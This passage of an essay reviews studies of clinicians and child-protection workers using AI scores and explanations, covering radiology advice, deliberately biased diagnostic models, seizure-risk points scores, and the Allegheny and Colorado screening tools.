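Six of the cases were usable for the comparison. Arrows raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. They were already right so often that they had little room to improve. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help them considerably too.

These figures measure how often doctors accepted correct advice, which is narrower than diagnostic skill. Every suggested diagnosis was correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if the doctor agreed with it, so a doctor who accepted everything without looking would have scored 100%. The experiment shows that arrows make non-specialists more willing to accept good advice, but it can't show whether arrows also make them more willing to accept bad advice. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject inaccurate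 advice.

The arrows were also probably better than many real explanations. A senior radiologist drew them and wrote all the advice, including the advice labelled as coming from an AI. A real system can highlight the wrong place, or the right place for the wrong reason. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) has the same limitation, because its participants also received only correct advice.

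### When the model is biased

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues included bad advice, which Gaube's experiment had left out. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with image explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

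Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the standard model's predictions and explanations than without AI. Most of that gain came from the predictions, and explanations added about 1.5 points, according to Senoner and colleagues. With a biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that drop.

This is the most worrying result for the idea that doctors can use explanations to catch a faulty model. These clinicians mostly didn't notice when a model was biased, even when they could see which parts of the image it relied on. The researchers chose how biased the models were, so the 11.3 points are a poor guide to how much harm an average hospital system would do.

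Senoner and colleagues suspect that seeing biased explanations lowered the clinicians' trust and made them less willing to use the good ones. The difference between the tasks may matter more. Inspecting a circuit board is mostly a matter of finding the right place, but a clinician also has to decide which disease the patient has. A heatmap that marks a cloudy area in a lung doesn't settle that question, because both pneumonia and heart failure can make a lung look cloudy.

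### Trials reported in 2026

More recent work gives little reason to expect large gains from highlighting alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviewed 51 studies and rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans three times: without AI, with an AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus a map of the pixels that influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map brought it to 88.5%, a further increase that was not statistically significant.

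The explanation came last, as in the visual puzzles, and this order may have hidden part of its effect. The result still closely matches the pooled analyses.

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) reports a more impressive improvement. Twenty physicians, half of them lung cancer specialists, each assessed ten real patients, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. Their accuracy in judging whether treatment would control the disease rose from 57% to 65%. They identified 87% of the positive cases, up from 72%, but raised slightly more false alarms.

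However, the study had no comparison with AI-only support, and the physicians were looking at each patient for the second time. The model was a logistic regression, which might have been readable without SHAP, so a third group that saw the weights would have been informative.

In all these experiments, the participants knew that nobody's treatment depended on their answers, and they could not examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. A doctor on a ward can do all three, which might help her catch more of a model's errors, but she also has interruptions and other patients waiting. Studies of systems in use include these conditions, but everyone in a hospital or agency usually sees the same screen, so there is no comparison group without the explanation.

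### Interpretable scores in hospitals

The best-documented interpretable models in medicine are points scores, and some of the newer ones were learned from data. One of these is 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. Many of these seizures cause no convulsions, so doctors can detect them only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. According to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (2025), the score combines the patient's history of seizures with five EEG patterns. A doctor can add up the points by hand and see which patterns raised the total.

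Such a score could help a hospital decide whom to monitor for longer. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (2025) points out that continuous EEG is laborious and costly, and that where equipment is scarce, a long recording for one patient may leave another without one.

Researchers have validated 2HELPS2B in emergency departments and intensive care units, finding that patients with higher scores had more seizures. This is good evidence that the score is accurate, but it doesn't show that patients do better when doctors use it. To test whether they do, researchers would have to compare wards that use the score with wards that don't, and measure missed seizures, hours of monitoring and patients' recovery.

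Even a clear benefit in such a trial wouldn't show that readability was the reason, because a black-box model that produced the same percentages might have helped just as much.

The tests of Bayesian rule lists on stroke and brain tumour patients also measured accuracy and not effects on decisions or patients.

### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

Some of the most detailed evidence on how professionals treat a model's mistakes comes from child protection. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When somebody reports possible neglect or abuse, the version described in Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) uses government records to estimate the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. Staff see a score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to investigate the family.

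Because of a software fault, the tool displayed the wrong score for some families. The database had returned zeros in place of real information, such as a child's earlier contact with the agency. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as an unplanned test, recalculating the scores that staff should have seen and comparing them with what staff did.

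The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The results supported their decisions, since more than half of the underestimated reports they investigated led the agency to open a case, compared with 15% of the others they investigated.

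Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They corrected these noticeably only at the top of the scale, where the tool marked some reports for mandatory investigation. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a marked report. Staff investigated 66% of all marked reports and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake.

A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model should have calculated, and the correct score might itself be a poor guide to the child's safety. The workers may simply have been reading the same records that the correct score would have used. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this was a large part of the explanation, because staff could still open the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might be less able to work from the records.

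The workers managed this without any explanation of the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues see two ways an explanation could have changed the result. If the screen had listed "no earlier reports" for a family with a long history, someone would probably have noticed the fault. But workers might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records, and so missed more of the errors.

### What the workers knew that the model did not

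Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched and interviewed nine of Allegheny's call screeners and four supervisors. The screeners knew many things that weren't in the records. In one case, the score seemed to be high because the report listed the father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but a possibly dangerous relative was visiting. Staff also recognised when separated parents kept reporting each other during a custody dispute, which could raise the score without any new danger to the child.

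The workers knew much less about the tool. The county publishes documentation, but the tool's designers deliberately told staff little about the model because they worried that workers would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. So the workers experimented by guessing scores before looking, or by running the tool with and without a particular family member to see what changed.

They learned a fair amount from these methods. They correctly believed that repeated reports and younger children raised the score. They also thought that adding people to a report raised it, which was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but the number of children had a negative weight. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 when nothing seemed to have changed, and could only conclude that the tool was unreliable.

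Several workers said they would use the score better if they knew what it was based on. One suggested listing the three most important factors. Others wanted to change an input and see the new score, which would give them a counterfactual explanation. These are requests, like those in the hospital interviews, and Kawakami and colleagues didn't test whether granting them would improve decisions.

Better explanations also wouldn't remove all the reasons for accepting a score. Some workers followed the tool against their own judgement because they thought managers were watching how often they overrode it. Overriding a high score also meant writing a justification, which they found tedious. A researcher who saw only the decisions might count this as overreliance and blame misplaced trust, even though the worker didn't trust the tool.

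Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, calculated that if every child the tool rated as high-risk had been investigated, 67.9% of the Black children reported and 50.0% of the white children would have been. Workers using the tool with their own discretion investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 percentage points instead of 17.9. The gap had been 7.8 points before the tool arrived, so the workers mainly prevented it from growing.

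It is unclear whether the workers were also more accurate than the tool. The researchers' first analysis put the tool 4.5 percentage points ahead, but after the county supplied corrected data, the tool was 2 points behind. The comparison is also difficult in principle because an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal, the outcome the tool is supposed to predict.

### A randomised trial of a score without explanations

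A trial in Colorado is much stronger evidence than the Allegheny studies because it randomized which families' scores the staff could see. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children reported to one county's child protection service. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a random group of households, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20, and they did so at least 73% of the time.

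Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower. The p-value for the index was 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the researchers had chosen the six components in advance but not the method of combining them. Hospital visits are also an indirect measure of maltreatment. Still, very few studies of decision support measure what happened to the people affected by the decisions.

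The teams improved without following the score mechanically. They investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest they talked more about recent changes in the family and who was living in the home. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history, which left the workers more time to consider the new allegation. They also estimate that the workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

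The workers knew what kinds of information the model used and what it predicted, but they received no reasons for individual scores. The model was a regression with several hundred possible inputs, and the county does not disclose which ones it used. So professionals can make better decisions with a model they can't read, at least when they have important information that it lacks. No group in the trial received explanations, so the trial doesn't show whether explanations would have improved decisions further or made them worse.

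### Scores that changed few decisions

A similar tool in another Colorado county had much less visible influence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings in Douglas County where staff discussed 207 reports, some with a score and some without. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score.

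When the score matched the team's view, the workers took it as confirmation and moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score differed from their view, they usually looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. Some of these reasons were sound, since the tool couldn't take account of the new allegation. Others were guesses. For example, workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool didn't use them.

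The two counties may differ partly because teams saw the score at different times. In Douglas County, teams saw it after they had discussed the report and reached a first view. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, they saw it after hearing the allegation but before their main discussion, when it could still influence what they talked about. Neither study tested the effect of timing, though, and a transcript may not show a score's effect if the score changes what people notice but nobody says they have changed their mind.

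The Douglas County teams could have learned from an explanation that criminal records weren't part of the score. But explanations could also have given them more reasons to dismiss scores they disliked. For example, a team that learned a score was high because of old reports would have good reason to discount it if those reports were malicious, but could also use the explanation as an excuse to discount it when they weren't.

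### Would a readable model be easier to understand?

An agency could use a simpler model instead of providing separate explanations, but staff might not understand it any better. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), a study of machine learning for public policy, Bell and colleagues tested whether simpler models are easier to understand. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), they found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and interpretable models were not inherently more explainable than black boxes.

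The first finding supports Rudin's view that a readable model needn't be less accurate. The second is awkward for her, because a model's simplicity is of little use to people who understand the model no better than a black box with a good explanation. It is consistent with the Stanford students' trouble describing a rule list. Like their experiment, it doesn't show how well people decide with the model.

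The screeners in Allegheny thought that listing more children raised the score. A readable model would have shown them that it lowered the score, but they would still have needed to learn from the phone call that the father was in jail.
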